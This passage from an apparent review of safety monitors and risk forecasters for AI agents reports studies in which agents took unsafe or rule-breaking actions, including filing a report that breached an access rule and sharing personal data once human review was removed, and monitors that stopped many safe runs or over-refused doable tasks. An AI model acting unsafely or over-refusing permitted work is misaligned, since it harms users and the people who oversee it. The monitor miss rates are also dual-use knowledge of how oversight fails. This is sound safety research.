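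A missed risk is worse if the agent treats the forecast as proof of safety, the same mistake a developer makes by trusting a clean test. In one run, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The predictor predicted no violation and the agent filed the report as drafted, but the evaluation recorded a breach of an access rule.

### Forecasts corrupted on purpose

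Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a forecast by corrupting it in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, replaced it with filler of the same length, or reversed the whole judgment so that dangerous actions looked safe and safe ones looked dangerous. They also replaced the forecast with evidence from a real trial of the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives some of the results for Qwen in the office tasks.

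| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgment | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a real trial | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gain persisted when the explanation was irrelevant and even when the forecast was reversed. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents don't faithfully use a forecast's content. That conclusion is too strong for four of the five corruptions, because they left the yes-or-no judgment of risk intact, so the gate could still block dangerous actions even though the agent lost the explanation. Task completion fell by 10.5 points when unrelated text replaced the explanation, which suggests that good explanations help an agent find an acceptable way to finish the job.

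The reversed forecast is a better test, but its high safety score is misleading. A reversed gate blocks the actions that the predictor classifies as safe, so the agent does very little and therefore breaks few rules. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but only 4.7 for completion. A precaution can therefore score very well on safety while being mistargeted and excessive.

The pattern varied by model. Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered Gemini's safety as well as its completion. Evidence from real trials also helped Gemini much more than forecasts did, raising its safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. The same evidence did not improve safety for Qwen or GLM.

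Even a real trial didn't eliminate violations, because it checks one action at a time and the agent can still go wrong later. In a household run with ordinary forecasts, a sound warning failed to prevent an unsafe action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the predictor's output recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off, so it proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. The run failed both its safety check and its task.

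If that risk score were a probability, the threshold rule from the release example would justify a limit of 0.7 only if blocking a safe action were more than twice as bad as missing a hazard. That is hard to believe when the hazard is water near live electricity, so the limit was as much at fault in this run as the forecast.

### Missed harms and needless stops

Forecasts can be more useful when a model has been trained to use them. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called Vanguard to forecast how a task would continue and then judge whether to stop it. They rewarded forecasts both for matching what happened next and for leading to the right verdict.

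Across three sets of tests, an average of 43 per cent of attacks and other dangerous tasks ended in harm without a guard, compared with 7.2 per cent with Vanguard. The forecast helped. When Xiong and colleagues had the guard judge without it, the figure rose to 12.3 per cent, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 68.0 to 55.7 per cent. When they gave the guard a summary of what really happened next, 5.2 per cent of the tests still ended in harm, so even perfect foresight would have prevented less than a third of the harm that Vanguard let through.

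Vanguard also protected better when it could see more of the task:

| Share of the task the guard could see | Tests ending in harm |
|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 7.2% |

These figures measure protection rather than the accuracy of the forecasts, but they show the evidence dilemma on a small scale. Making the guard more cautious does not easily resolve the dilemma, since one such version reduced harm to 3.4 per cent but completion of harmless tasks fell to 46.4 per cent.

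*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 monitors on recorded agent runs, counting the unsafe runs they missed and the safe runs they flagged. ShieldAgent missed 4.7 per cent of the unsafe runs but flagged 65.3 per cent of the safe ones. Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 47.0 per cent and flagged 19.1 per cent. At these rates, if 100 of every 10,000 runs were dangerous, ShieldAgent would miss about 5 of them and flag about 6,465 safe runs, while Llama-Guard-3-8B would miss 47 and flag about 1,891.

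| Monitor | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 5 | 6,465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 1,733 |
| StepSafe-8B | 22 | 2,495 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 47 | 1,891 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 76 | 5,079 |

Replacing Llama-Guard with ShieldAgent would catch 42 more dangerous runs but stop about 4,570 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed harm is at least 108 times as bad as a needless stop. That could be true if the agent controls a power station, but probably not if it books meeting rooms. GPT-5.6 Sol catches more dangerous runs than Llama-Guard and stops fewer safe ones, though running a large model at every step may cost more. Qwen3Guard is both excessive and inadequate, since stopping half of all runs at random would catch more dangerous runs and interrupt fewer safe ones. Its designers built it to recognise harmful text, and many harmful actions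 look innocent when read alone.

A monitor can stop a dangerous run without having detected the danger. The smaller version of StepSafe first intervened two or more steps before the harm in 19.5 per cent of dangerous runs. Gu and colleagues say such early stops interrupt actions unrelated to the harm or reflect a false alarm, but a count of prevented harms would include them as successes.

### Safe completion and blanket refusal

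An agent that refuses every request never does harm, so a useful test must distinguish refusal from doing the job safely. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of similar tasks. Each pair has one task that the agent can complete without causing the harm and one that it can't, where it should ask, warn, suggest an alternative or refuse.

Suppose a user asks an agent to switch off devices around the house. If the agent can choose which devices to switch off, it can fulfil the request safely by leaving the refrigerator and the security camera on. If the user insists on switching off everything, the agent can't fulfil the request safely. An agent that always refused would look perfect on the second task, but the first would show that it also refuses requests it could fulfil safely.

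Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 tasks. The leading models acted unsafely on 5 to 7 per cent of the tasks that could be done safely and on 27 to 40 per cent of those that could not. For ordinary open models, the figures were 12 to 22 per cent and 58 to 83 per cent. Open models with special safety training refused more of the tasks they could have done safely than other open models did. The leading models rarely refused such tasks, so their main weakness was acting when they should have refused.

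Small changes in the situation could also undo safe behaviour. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for a person to review an action before it took effect, models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases that they had handled safely before. In one example, models that had withheld customers' personal data shared it after the user approved the sharing in advance and became unavailable, even though the data was just as sensitive as before.

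A panel of AI judges produced the labels in this study. In a validation sample, AI judges agreed with people 79 per cent of the time about whether an action was safe. That is good enough to support the large gaps, but not to rank models that score within a few points of each other. The study also examines only the agent's next action, so it can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake or make it worse.

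Robots also have to carry out the precaution physically. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 23 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as watering a plant beside a power strip. To do this safely, the robot has to move the strip before pouring. A robot that refuses a task it could have done safely gets no credit for safe success. For three models, instructions that stressed safety increased the share of runs that ended safely, but the share that ended safely with the task completed rose for some models and fell for others.

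Agents also acted unsafely after recognising a hazard. In a cutting task with a person nearby, GPT-4o mini identified the danger in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely. Shang and colleagues found that about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even when its written reasoning had identified the risk and described the consequences. Better forecasts would do little to make these agents safer, because they had already identified the danger.

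### Checking before an action that can't be undone

An agent can limit how much it checks by checking only before actions it can't reverse. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base on the Moon. Two of the rover's operations are irreversible: removing a module from a live power unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks into place. The base's inventory records may be wrong, and permission from Earth takes about five minutes to arrive.

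Huang and colleagues compared three rules for a rover. Under the permissive rule, the rover acts unless it knows that some condition for the action is false. Under the strict rule, it verifies every condition before every action. Their own rule is permissive about reversible actions and strict about irreversible ones. The rover can reach for a spare part without checking that it is there, since a mistake loses only a few seconds, but before handing over cargo it must confirm that it has the right item and that the destination is empty.

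In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the strict and mixed rules never led to a hazardous action, while the permissive rule did in about 7 per cent of trials. In more detailed simulations with an AI model as planner, the typical mission under the mixed rule took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run of the same mission. Under the strict rule it took 1.50 times as long.

The strict rule could also leave the rover stuck. The rover needs an empty gripper to read the label that shows whether a shelf is free, but under the strict rule it can't put down what it is holding until it knows that a shelf is free. Of the 328 trials in which the strict rover ran out of planning attempts, 319 involved uncertainty about what was in its gripper. Demanding proof of safety before any release of a new technology can create the same problem, because some of the evidence may only come from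 releasing it.

The researchers also sabotaged some plans by moving the irreversible action to the front or deleting the checks before it. Under the permissive rule, the sabotaged plans led to 333 hazardous actions, but 325 of these came from plans that lacked a check before the irreversible action even without the sabotage. The main fault was the permissive rule, which accepted conditions that were merely not known to be false. A designer who saw only the accidents might have mistargeted the repair by trying to make the planner less error-prone.

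The AI planner made the same kind of mistake without any sabotage. In 58 runs under the mixed rule, it proposed an irreversible action that depended on an unverified condition 19 times. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the rover held back all 23. Under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight of them were hazardous. When the rover held back a cargo handover, the check usually took 5.7 seconds, but on one mission it had to put the cargo down first and lost about eight minutes.

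The guarantee depends on good sensors, but when they gave a wrong reading 5 per cent of the time, only 2 of 1,000 trials included a hazardous action. The list of conditions matters more, because the rover doesn't check any that the engineers left out. They had to specify in advance which actions were irreversible and what had to be true before each one.

Such a list is harder to write for an office agent, which might send an email, publish a document or delete a file in countless ways. The check also has to provide evidence, as it did when the rover read a label or waited for an answer from Earth. The agent that filed the compliance report was right to stop before an irreversible action, but it relied on another model's forecast instead.
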